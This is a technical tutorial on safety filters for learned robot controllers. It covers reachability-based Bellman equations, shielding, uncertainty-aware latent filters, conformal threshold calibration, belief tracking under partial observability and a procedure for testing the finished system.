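Even a well-trained policy can choose a fatal action, for example when something happens that no simulator included. A safety filter checks each proposed action while the robot runs and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. It needs only the current state and the proposed action, so the same filter can check actions from a neural network, an older controller or a person with a joystick.

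### Checking for a way out

By the time a failure is visible, it is too late to prevent, so a filter predicts whether the robot will still be able to avoid failure after the proposed action. Suppose a robot runs towards an edge at 2 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.5 metres to stop. When it is 0.8 metres from the edge, the policy proposes to keep running. The filter allows this because the robot could still stop after reaching 0.6 metres. At 0.6 metres the policy proposes to keep running again, but that would leave only 0.4 metres, so the filter brakes instead and the robot stops 0.1 metres from the edge.

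The safety Bellman equation puts this check into a form that a learning algorithm can use:

Q(z, a) = min(r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′))

Here z is the current state, a is the proposed action, and z′ is the next state. The term r is the safety margin of z, not a reward. It is positive in normal operation and negative in a failure. Q is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes action a now and the safest available actions from then on. If Q is negative, taking a leads to failure no matter what the robot does afterwards.

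An ordinary value function sums rewards, so high rewards at other times can offset a fall, whereas taking a minimum prevents this. The maximum over later actions also makes Q independent of the policy being checked, unlike the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, which estimates the probability of failure under a particular policy.

A robot with three possible states shows how the calculation works.

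| State | Margin r | What the actions lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 2 | Walking on leads back to this state, and sprinting leads to sliding |
| Sliding | 1 | Braking and sprinting both lead to a fall |
| Fallen | −1 | Every action leads back to this state |

1. In the fallen state, Q is min(−1, −1) = −1.
2. In the sliding state, Q is min(1, −1) = −1 for both actions. The robot is still upright, but nothing can save it.
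3. For sprinting from the walking state, Q is min(2, −1) = −1.
4. For walking on, the next state is the same as the current one, so Q = min(2, max(Q, −1)). If the calculation starts from the margin, 2, it stays there.

The filter therefore allows the robot to walk on and replaces any proposal to sprint.

The last equation has other solutions too, since any number from −1 to 2 satisfies it. Algorithms avoid this ambiguity with a discount γ:

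Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · r + γ · min(r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′))

The value of walking on now has only one solution, 2. But a low discount factor gives little weight to dangers more than a step or two away. With γ = 0.5, sprinting has a value of 1 and looks safe, while with γ = 0.9999 its value is very close to −1.

Control engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows that it can give early warning of a failure. In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked against two blocks. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but a classifier that recognised fallen blocks detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

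### Three designs and their assumptions

**Model-predictive shielding** uses simulation to check whether the agent can still reach safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), the developer prepares a backup policy, such as braking to a standstill. The filter then repeats four steps.

1. Simulate the policy's proposed action for one step.
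2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, without failing on the way, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

If the robot starts in a state from which the backup works, it will only reach other such states. At each step, either the filter has confirmed that the backup will work from the next state, or the robot is following a backup path that the filter has already checked. The proof assumes that the dynamics model is exact and deterministic and that the robot perceives every obstacle accurately.

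The backup consists of a recovery policy, which brings the robot to rest and can be trained with reinforcement learning, and a second controller, which keeps it there. If the robot would topple without active control, the second controller must come with a region of states in which it provably works. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics, and *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup alongside the main policy.

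**Robust shielding** limits the chance of failure when transition probabilities are unknown. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this using the confidence intervals and worst-case updates of a robust MDP. The method calculates the lowest chance of failure that the agent can guarantee from each state. The shield also keeps a budget, which is the chance of failure it may still allow. It permits an action only if the expected budget after the action, under the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current budget.

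The robot in the earlier example slipped on 5 of 1,000 fast landings. If every slip is a fall and the robot may fall in at most 2% of runs, a shield that uses the best estimate, 0.005, allows four fast landings per run. If the true chance is 0.01, which is within the 95% interval, four landings carry a 3.9% risk of a fall. A robust shield uses the upper end of that interval, 0.0116, and allows one. If the robot does not slip on that landing, the remaining risk budget is (0.02 − 0.0116)/(1 − 0.0116), or 0.85%. The shield can then allow a second fast landing with a probability of at most 73%.

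Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, any policy obeying the shield meets the safety limit during both training and use. In their tests on a media-streaming problem and two grid games, shields built from best estimates often failed to meet the limit when there were few samples, while robust shields met it. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests.

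The method needs a finite set of safety-relevant states and samples of every action in each state. Collecting those samples at the edge of a real platform would be dangerous, so they will usually come from a simulator, and the guarantee then covers only the simulator's probabilities. Samples alone also cannot show that an event never happens, so the developer has to know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each possible transition.

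**Latent safety filters** are suited to hazards that no one has equations for, such as sweets sliding out of a soft bag. Nakamura and colleagues build one in five steps.

1. Record the robot at work, including some failures, and label each image as safe or failed.
2. Train a world model, which compresses each image into an internal description z, called a latent state, and predicts the next z after an action.
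3. Train a classifier that turns z into a safety margin r.
4. Train Q and a backup policy on rollouts inside the world model, using the discounted safety Bellman equation.
5. In use, predict the latent state after the proposed action. If its safety value is above a small threshold, carry out the action, and otherwise use the backup policy.

In a test of the filter, a Franka robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles. Its policy was trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so the arm tended to grip the wrong end. The filter reduced the share of runs with a spill from 73.4% to 26.4%, and three of the four remaining spills involved a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

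| Design | Assumption about the dynamics | Assumption about sensing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive shielding | An exact model, and a backup that works from the starting state | The robot knows its true state and all obstacles | No failures |
| Robust shielding | Finitely many safety-relevant states, and intervals that contain the true probabilities | The robot knows which of those states it is in | Chance of failure below a set limit, with a stated confidence |
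| Latent safety filter | A world model that predicts failures correctly | The images reveal the danger | None |

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Errors in a world model can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and an obstacle, where the training data never showed a car entering the obstacle. The model predicted that a car driving into the obstacle would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on that prediction would learn that driving into the obstacle is harmless.

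Their method, UNISafe, counts a very uncertain prediction as a failure in its own right:

r = min(ℓ(z), κ(ε − u))

Here ℓ(z) is the classifier's margin, u is the uncertainty of the predicted step, ε is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. The combined margin is negative if the robot has failed or if u exceeds ε. The safety Bellman equation propagates this margin back to earlier states, so the filter also avoids states from which a step with too much uncertainty is inevitable. In the three-state example, the numbers would be the same if the "fallen" state were labeled "unfamiliar".

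UNISafe measures u by the disagreement among five or ten networks, after subtracting the random noise that each network predicts. This measure therefore has the same weaknesses as other uses of ensemble disagreement to estimate real error.

A high reward can outweigh an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's, whereas a filter enforces its limit regardless of reward. Seo and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated task in which an arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty failed in 63% of runs. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%, although the arm then ran out of time in another 33%.

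### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

The filter blocks familiar actions if the limit ε is too low and lets the robot enter unfamiliar situations if ε is too high. Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold from past scores with a guarantee about the next score.

Suppose a developer records nine ordinary runs and gives each a score for how uncertain the model was:

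0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.3

The threshold should cover a new run with a probability of at least 80%. With N scores and a permitted error α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(N + 1) rounded up. Here k is 8, and the eighth smallest score is 1.6. The new run is equally likely to have any rank among the ten runs that include it. Its score exceeds 1.6 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%.

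This argument works for any distribution of scores, but it requires the ten runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but a tenth run on a different floor is not exchangeable with the first nine. Steps within a run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore give each run one score, the uncertainty level that 90% or 95% of its steps stay below.

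For a real arm playing Jenga, calibration used 30 runs and allowed 10% error both across runs and across the steps within a run, so the threshold was the 28th smallest score. A new run under the same conditions then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps. That chance is an average over possible sets of 30 calibration runs. For about one set in 20, the threshold would cover less than 81% of new runs.

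The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but not the chance of missing an unfamiliar danger. Limiting misses requires calibration on known hazards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates a filter this way. The filter gives each action a danger score and refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. With 598 held-out hazardous actions and a permitted miss rate of 2%, the threshold is the 11th-lowest of their scores. A new hazardous action from the same source then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold. A developer needs at least 49 recorded hazardous actions to set a 2% limit with this method.

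### What the uncertainty-aware filter prevented

In the block task, Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with the plain latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues, using one task policy trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by imitation. The hard version of the task varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. The table shows the share of runs in which a block fell, and its last column shows the share in which the arm ran out of time under UNISafe.

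| Policy and version | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, normal | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation, normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, hard | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row and also raised the share of successful runs, for example from 58% to 72% in the first row. It did so by intervening much more often than the plain filter, replacing 37.7% of actions in that row compared with 7.2%. With the imitation policy, the plain filter did worse than no filter, so adding a filter is not always harmless.

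The benefit depends on gaps in the training data. For a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, the filters were trained on 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. The plain filter misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. When the car started heading for the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe in 82% of cases and the plain filter in 63%. Across all starting positions from which the car could be kept safe, both filters succeeded about 97% of the time. With 500 random drives in the data, the two filters were equally accurate.

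On the real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled a Jenga tower. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe. This is good evidence that UNISafe can interrupt sequences known to cause a collapse. It does not give a failure rate for normal use, because every sequence was chosen for having toppled the tower and the blocks were always arranged the same way.

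### When the model is wrong

A filter can carry out its check correctly and still let the robot fall. If the floor in the braking example is slippery and the robot can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 0.67 metres to stop. The filter doesn't brake until the robot is 0.6 metres from the edge, so the robot goes over. If the filter had used the lower braking figure, it would have braked at 0.8 metres and the robot would have stopped with 13 centimetres to spare.

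The latent filter failed in the same way when Nakamura and colleagues replaced the Skittles with M&M's. Changing the colour of the Skittles bag did not affect the filter's performance, but the M&M's bags were stiffer. The filter did not prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bag. In one case it intervened before the spill but could not stop it.

Uncertainty estimates do not always reveal such errors. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a simulated car on a track with a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score that UNISafe uses stayed low throughout the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

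At every step, their own filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It uses recent distances to set a radius q around the next prediction, then uses the lowest safety value within that radius. Prediction error rose as the car entered the slippery zone, so the filter intervened early enough to steer around the obstacle.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which corrects its own error rate as it goes:

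α ← α + λ(α* − miss)

Here α* is the target share of misses, λ is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The radius covers a share 1 − α of past errors, so a miss lowers α and widens the radius. The long-run share of misses approaches the target even if conditions change and the errors are not exchangeable. With a target of 10% and λ = 0.05, the share is guaranteed to be within 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps, but only within 19 after 100. This guarantee doesn't restrict when misses happen, so they may fall at the edge of a platform. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius at a value chosen from calibration runs, so their guarantee for the complete filter does assume exchangeability. The filter can react only after the first bad prediction, so the robot must still have room to recover by then.

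### When there is no safe fallback

All three designs assume that a safe action exists when the filter needs one. A robot that starts in mid-air or already sliding has none, and a robot can lose its fallback when a sensor fails or a person steps in front of it.

A filter may also miss a fallback that exists. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated a state as unsafe if the only escape was to the right.

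As a last resort, if the backup action is also too uncertain, UNISafe halts the robot and asks for human help. In the Jenga task, this happened when the camera image differed greatly from the training images, but not when only a block's colour changed. Halting is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table, but it would make a running humanoid or a drone crash, so those robots need a fallback that works without the world model.

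### When the threshold comes from other conditions

A small error in the threshold can have a large effect. In another test with the simulated car, Seo and colleagues raised their calibrated threshold by 0.3, and the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe rose from 5% to 56%. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 instead reduced the share of safe states that the filter classified correctly from 93% to 85%.

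Conditions in use can differ from those during calibration even if the robot and the room stay the same. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions, but in use it checks actions proposed by a planner, which steers the robot toward particular places and movements. They leave a guarantee for the planner's actions to future work. Until such a guarantee exists, a developer can calibrate on runs of the policy that the filter will check, and recalibrate whenever the policy, the camera or the load changes.

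A filter with a low overall miss rate can also often miss one kind of hazard. One filter in the study missed 1.8% of all hazards, within the 2% limit, but it missed 15% of those caused by a block in the robot's path.

### When the filter blocks nearly everything

A filter that refuses every action never misses an unsafe one, but it also keeps the robot from doing its task. Bastani notes that if the backup policy works only when the robot is already at rest, the shield never lets the robot move. Tightening a threshold can have a similar effect. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter based on the chance of failure, like that of Srinivasan and colleagues. Lowering its permitted risk from 10% to 5% reduced failures from 28% to 22% of runs, but the share of runs in which the robot neither failed nor finished rose from 4% to 70%.

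Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this conservatism comes from the latent state itself. They group recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. Suppose 100 safe actions fall into three cells: 40 in a cell with no hazardous actions, 50 in a cell with one and 10 in a cell with nine. The overlap is 60%. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell can't reject every recorded hazardous action without also rejecting this share of the safe ones, which is 60 actions in the example.

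The experiments tested three ways of using safety labels in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. All the filters were calibrated to miss 2% of hazards.

| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a wall contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on top of the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% |
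| The world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| A separate image encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% |
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% |

The filter with the separate encoder let the ball reach as many goals as it did without a filter, and still prevented most contacts. The other two filters were safer against the walls, but mainly because they stopped the ball in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal. Their latent states contained little or no information about the block, so they could not distinguish a clear path from an obstructed one.

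The overlap ranks the designs better than it predicts their behaviour. The trained filters can make different decisions within a cell, which is why the first one refused 30% of safe actions instead of the predicted 96%. The 96% figure also depends on the size of the cells, and fell to about 85% with twice as many. The study covers one maze and one world model. For a developer, the most useful result may be that a stricter limit makes the filters refuse more safe actions. Reducing the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder, and from 30% to 67% with the classifier on the world model.

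Replacing an action outright can also stop a task that could have continued with a small correction. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a switching filter kept the sweets in the bag but also stopped the robot from lifting it. The paper's alternative looks for the action closest to the proposed one whose safety value is at least a set fraction of the best available value. On the real arm, this raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 38% to 80%.

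Searching for the closest safe action takes time, however. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares 200 candidate actions at each step, which takes about 220 milliseconds, but the control loop allows only 50. The simulator paused during each search, but a real robot would keep moving while the filter was still searching.

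## Checking whether the sensors reveal the danger

A safety filter can only block dangers that its inputs reveal. A robot's camera can give an accurate image of a pan on a hotplate without showing whether the pan is at 60 °C or 80 °C. Training the robot to withstand deliberately falsified observations does not solve this problem, because the image is accurate. The robot has to infer the temperature from earlier readings, measure it with another sensor, or choose actions that are safe at either temperature.

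### Updating a belief after each reading

Suppose a delivery robot has a detector for obstacles on the path ahead. Before any reading, the probability of an obstacle is 0.05. The detector misses 10% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 5% of clear paths. If it stays silent, either it has missed an obstacle, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or the path is clear and there is no false alarm, with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The probability of an obstacle is now

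0.005/(0.005 + 0.9025) ≈ 0.0055

If the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for braking, driving on has an expected penalty of 5.5, so the robot should still brake. Braking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 0.001. A policy that acted on the most likely state, a clear path, would drive on.

If a second silent reading is independent of the first, it lowers the probability of an obstacle to about 0.0006. Driving on then has an expected cost of 0.58, so the robot should no longer brake. But if fog causes all the misses and lasts through both readings, the detector misses the obstacle the second time whenever it missed it the first. The probability then stays near 0.006, and the robot should still brake.

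Even partial dependence between misses can change whether the robot should brake. If a detector that has just missed an obstacle has more than a 17% chance of missing it again, the robot should brake even after two readings that show no obstacle. This probability cannot be calculated from the average miss rate alone, but a developer can measure it by placing known obstacles in front of the robot in varied conditions and counting how often one miss follows another.

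Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the general rule for updating a belief b after an action a and a new observation o′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum over all earlier states s gives the predicted probability of each new state s′. O(o′ | s′) is the probability of the observation in the new state, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. Nothing moved in the obstacle example, but if a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping onto a clear path between the readings, the probability that the path is blocked after two independent silent readings is 0.0016, and the robot should brake after all.

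The rule assumes that each reading depends only on the current state. Fog breaks this assumption unless the state includes the fog, so a robot can apply the rule correctly and still become too confident.

The robot can also use its belief to calculate how much another reading would reduce its expected loss. After the first silent reading, braking gives a loss of 1. Taking a second, independent reading before choosing gives an average loss of 0.61, so the robot should slow down and take it if doing so adds no more than 0.39. In lasting fog, a second reading reduces the expected loss by almost nothing.

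### Memory in place of a belief

The exact belief update requires the probabilities P and O and is practical only for small problems, so most deep reinforcement learning relies on memory instead. A recurrent network stores a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it at every step using the last action and the new observation. The exact update combines the old belief with the same two inputs, but the network learns its update rule from the reward.

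Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks learn to track the belief, using maze and hiking tasks for which they could calculate or closely approximate it. They estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the belief, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It grew during training, and networks that reached higher values earned higher returns. Information about variables that did not matter for the task decreased. This suggests that a network will not keep track of a hazard that never affected its reward or cost in training.

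A four-legged robot provides a physical example. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) uses a recurrent encoder to combine terrain measurements with the robot's sense of its own body. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes this robot walking onto a block of foam. The encoder first placed the ground at the top of the foam. After a foot went through, the estimate moved down to the solid ground below and stayed there.

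Some robots calculate an explicit belief about the state outside the policy network. A particle filter, for example, keeps many weighted guesses of the state and updates them after each sensor reading. The developer can then directly limit the probability of a dangerous state. After an accident, investigators can check whether the belief was wrong or the policy chose a poor action.

The policy network still needs a summary of the particles, and a poor summary can omit the danger. If an obstacle is equally likely to be a metre to the left or a metre to the right, its average position is straight ahead, where it cannot be. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which two different arrangements of hazards give beliefs with the same mean and covariance. A policy that receives only those two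 statistics cannot distinguish safe places from hazardous ones. Gupta and colleagues also found that pretraining the summary to predict a hidden target's position could reduce success. A single predicted position omits the uncertainty that would lead the robot to look before acting.

Safety filters can also use explicit beliefs. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a filter that uses particles to represent an unknown number of moving objects, and tested it underwater on a real robot. Earlier filters of this type limited the risk at each moment. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) extends the approach to limit risk over a whole mission.

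### Where memory fails

A policy cannot remember information that its sensors never received. In *STEP*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid that succeeded in 98 of 100 real trials on stairs, platforms, gaps and stepping stones. In simulation, they froze the depth image so that the policy received no new visual information. All four versions of the policy failed every trial on gaps and stepping stones, but the main version still climbed stairs in every trial and descended them in 84.5%.

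The real robot also climbed and descended stairs backwards in 20 of 20 trials, although its camera could not see the steps behind it. In one recorded sequence, a foot hit a stair and the robot's later footsteps were free of collisions. The results on stairs and gaps probably differ because the robot can locate a stair by bumping it with a foot, but at a gap it gets no informative contact until it falls.

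The *STEP* policy keeps only 0.08 seconds of body measurements and a single depth image, so it could not have retained terrain information for long. *CAP* has a recurrent world model that can carry terrain information through a brief loss of vision. With the camera partly blocked, its humanoid succeeded in 19 of 20 real trials. With the camera fully covered, it succeeded in all five trials on stairs but in none of the 15 on platforms, gaps and mixed terrain. During a long loss of vision, the world model keeps predicting terrain like that in its training data, which may differ from the real ground. As in the fog example, more frames do not help when the same cause obscures all of them.

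Memory can also preserve an error. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of simple video games, one showing the full state and the other hiding part of it. When the full state is visible, the value of the current position doesn't depend on earlier images, but in all seven memory designs they tested, images from the first two thirds of an episode still significantly influenced the value estimates.

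Wang and colleagues then added noise to a single past image. In recurrent networks, the disturbance could stay in the hidden state and change the preferred action long afterwards. Shuffling the first few images of an episode had similar effects, although each image was familiar. The researchers did not test world models, which also learn to predict the next observation and may be less vulnerable. A developer can check a robot's policy in the same way by inserting one unusual frame into a recorded run and counting the steps before the actions return to normal.

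### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

With an explicit belief, a designer chooses the variables, so the robot can at least represent its uncertainty about a pan's temperature. A latent world model learns its own description of the world from recorded observations, and that description may leave out temperature altogether. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, distinguish two resulting problems:

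- In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not show whether the system is violating a safety limit now.
- In a *prediction gap*, the observations show a failure once it happens, but not reliably in advance.

In one experiment that produced an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72 °C, but the ordinary policy left the pan on the plate, so the safety filter had to lift it in time. One filter used only a colour camera and the other also used an infrared camera. Each ran 20 times. The colour-camera filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials, while the filter with infrared always lifted it.

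The colour-camera filter often signalled that intervention was needed, but its backup policy did not lift the pan. The world model's predictions may explain why. In one recorded sequence, the arm lifted the pan and the wax stayed safe, but the colour-camera model predicted overheating. If a model predicts that lifting the pan is no safer than waiting, a backup policy trained inside it is unlikely to learn to lift it.

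A simulated version with a vehicle on a hot plate shows a worse form of the problem. Burn damage becomes visible in the colour images only after the vehicle leaves the plate. The filter trained on colour images therefore stopped the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without looking burnt. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time. A filter that avoids states its classifier recognises as failures will also avoid observations that would reveal a failure that has already occurred, if the training data allow it.

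In the prediction gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. One world model used only a colour camera, which showed spilled rice clearly but not whether the bottle contained any. A second also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filter, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake once.

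### Measuring what the sensors leave out

Kim and colleagues propose one diagnostic for each gap. The diagnostic for estimation gaps measures how much an observation X reveals about the current safety label Y:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X))/H(Y)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) measures the uncertainty that remains after it. A score of 0 means that the observation reveals nothing about the label, and 1 means that it determines the label. In practice, the developer trains a simple linear classifier on the world model's encoding of the observation, calibrates the classifier's probabilities, and uses its average prediction loss in place of H(Y | X).

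This score can reveal a problem that accuracy misses. If 10% of recorded states are unsafe, a classifier that ignores the image and always gives a 10% chance of danger has an information score of 0, even though its answer of "safe" is right 90% of the time.

The diagnostic for prediction gaps gives the world model three recorded frames and the robot's next 16 actions. The model predicts the outcomes without further observations, and the developer compares these predictions with what happened. The last column of the table gives the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and lower when the model misses dangers or raises false alarms.

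| Task and sensors | Information score | Accuracy on current safety | F1 for predicted safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.22 | 87.0% | 0.899 |
| Wax, colour and infrared | 0.85 | 97.9% | 0.986 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.96 | 99.4% | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour and touch | 0.97 | 99.5% | 0.991 |

The problem in the wax task shows up much more clearly in the information score than in accuracy. The score is only a lower bound on the information in the encoding, because a linear classifier may fail to extract all of it. The wax evaluation was also small, with 40 recorded runs, a tenth of which were used for the final scores.

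In the rice task, the danger is hard to see from either overall score. The camera-only model scored 0.988 on prediction, although it greatly underestimated the risk just before real spills. Most of the recorded moments were probably easy, either because no spill was near or because rice was already visible. When Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. That comparison requires the extra sensor, but a developer without one can still score predictions separately on sequences that start safely and end in failure, since those are the cases where a filter has to act.

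### Using extra information only in training

Adding an infrared camera to every robot would close the estimation gap in the wax task, but it may be too expensive. Kim and colleagues tried using infrared images only in training. Their third world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images. Information available in training but not when the robot is deployed is called privileged information.

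The table compares the resulting filters. The temperatures are averages at the moment of intervention, with standard deviations. They are converted from the brightness of the infrared image, assuming that brightness maps linearly to temperature over the image's range of 57 to 77 °C.

| Infrared images | Pan lifted | Temperature at intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 of 20 trials | 69 ± 6 °C |
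| In training only | 20 of 20 | 67 ± 4 °C |
| In training and use | 20 of 20 | 71 ± 1.5 °C |

When training included infrared data, the backup policy learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, and the F1 score for predictions rose from 0.899 to 0.943. But the information score was 0.15, no better than before, because the colour image still did not show the temperature. The filter could not measure how close the pan was to overheating, so it intervened earlier on average and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera.

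Developers more often give privileged information to the critic, which the robot does not need after training. The humanoids in *STEP* and *CAP* both learned this way. If a clear path and a path with a hidden obstacle look the same, an ordinary critic assigns both the same average value, while a privileged critic can value each correctly. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves that, for critics linear in their features, privileged information removes the error caused by states that look alike. It also notes that some earlier methods of this kind gave biased policy updates, and that a critic using both the history and the true state avoids this bias.

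The critic does not need the whole state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst et al., 2025) shows that the critic can be given any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy gradient. In the paper's tests, well-chosen signals worked as well as the full state or better. For the pan, the temperature alone might be enough.

Privileged information is riskier when given to a teacher that another policy copies. The four-legged robot on the foam learned successfully from a teacher with perfect knowledge of the terrain. But suppose a teacher knows whether there is an obstacle around a blind corner. It brakes in the 5% of cases with an obstacle and drives on in the rest. It never demonstrates slowing down to look, because it already knows what is there. A student that cannot see around the corner can only copy the teacher's average behaviour, so it drives on 95% of the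 time, whether or not there is an obstacle.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured this effect on a small grid with obstacles. The teacher observed all the neighbouring cells, while the student observed only the three in front of it and had to turn to see the others. The teacher always reached the goal, but students trained by two standard imitation methods reached it in only 12% and 15% of runs.

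To fix this, the researchers train the teacher on an encoding that keeps only the information both agents have. They train the encoder to produce matching encodings for teacher and student observations from the same moment, and different encodings for observations from different moments. The reward does not affect the encoder, so it cannot reintroduce the teacher's private information. With this method the student always reached the goal, but its success rate fell to 18% when the researchers let the reward shape the encoder.

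The teacher was unnecessary on this grid, because ordinary reinforcement learning also solved it. On a harder task, where the agent had to collect health packs, Mammadov and colleagues reached 98% success with a teacher, compared with 78% without one. They give no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher does.

### Calibrating for a danger the robot cannot foresee

In the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold by conformal prediction. They recorded 50 action sequences that caused spills and took the highest failure probability the model had predicted during each. With a permitted miss rate of 12%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of these values. It was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. The camera-only robot therefore had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill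 was 2% or more.

Each filter then ran in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one. Both robots spilled rice from the full bottle in 14% of trials, close to the 12% target. The robot with touch poured the empty bottle in 60% of trials, and the camera-only robot did so in 18%. The guarantee would not cover a different bottle or pouring policy.

The camera-only robot's two pouring rates, 14% and 18%, are nearly the same because it can barely tell a full bottle from an empty one. Moving the threshold would therefore mainly trade spills for refusals to pour. To do better, the robot needs information about the contents before it pours, such as the bottle's weight.

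## Testing the trained system before use

A robust training method or safety filter protects a robot only if its assumptions about the floor, the sensors and the data hold. The developer therefore has to test the finished policy, filter and perception software together on the onboard computer that will run them.

### A test procedure

1. Freeze the policy, the filter's threshold and the software, and test again after any change to them.
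2. Define a failure before the first run, and record failures and cost as well as reward for every episode.
3. Change the dynamics, the sensor readings, the motor commands and the delays one at a time, from mild to severe.
4. Change several of them together.
5. Search for the disturbances that do the most harm to this particular policy.
6. Train new policies from other random seeds and repeat the tests.

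If the policy keeps learning between runs, the results come from several different controllers. Picking the best-scoring of many saved versions also makes the result look too good. Suppose 20 versions all fail in 5% of runs, and the developer tests each one 100 times. There is a better than even chance that at least one will fail at most once. The developer should therefore choose a version on one set of runs and measure its failure rate on new ones.

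Reward cannot replace the failure count, because some sensor errors raise reward and cost together.

Delay needs its own tests because every sensor reading may be correct but out of date. With a delay of 80 milliseconds, a robot running towards an edge at 2.5 metres per second is 20 centimetres closer to it than its camera image shows. Commands can also reach the motors late, and an overloaded computer can make the time between actions irregular.

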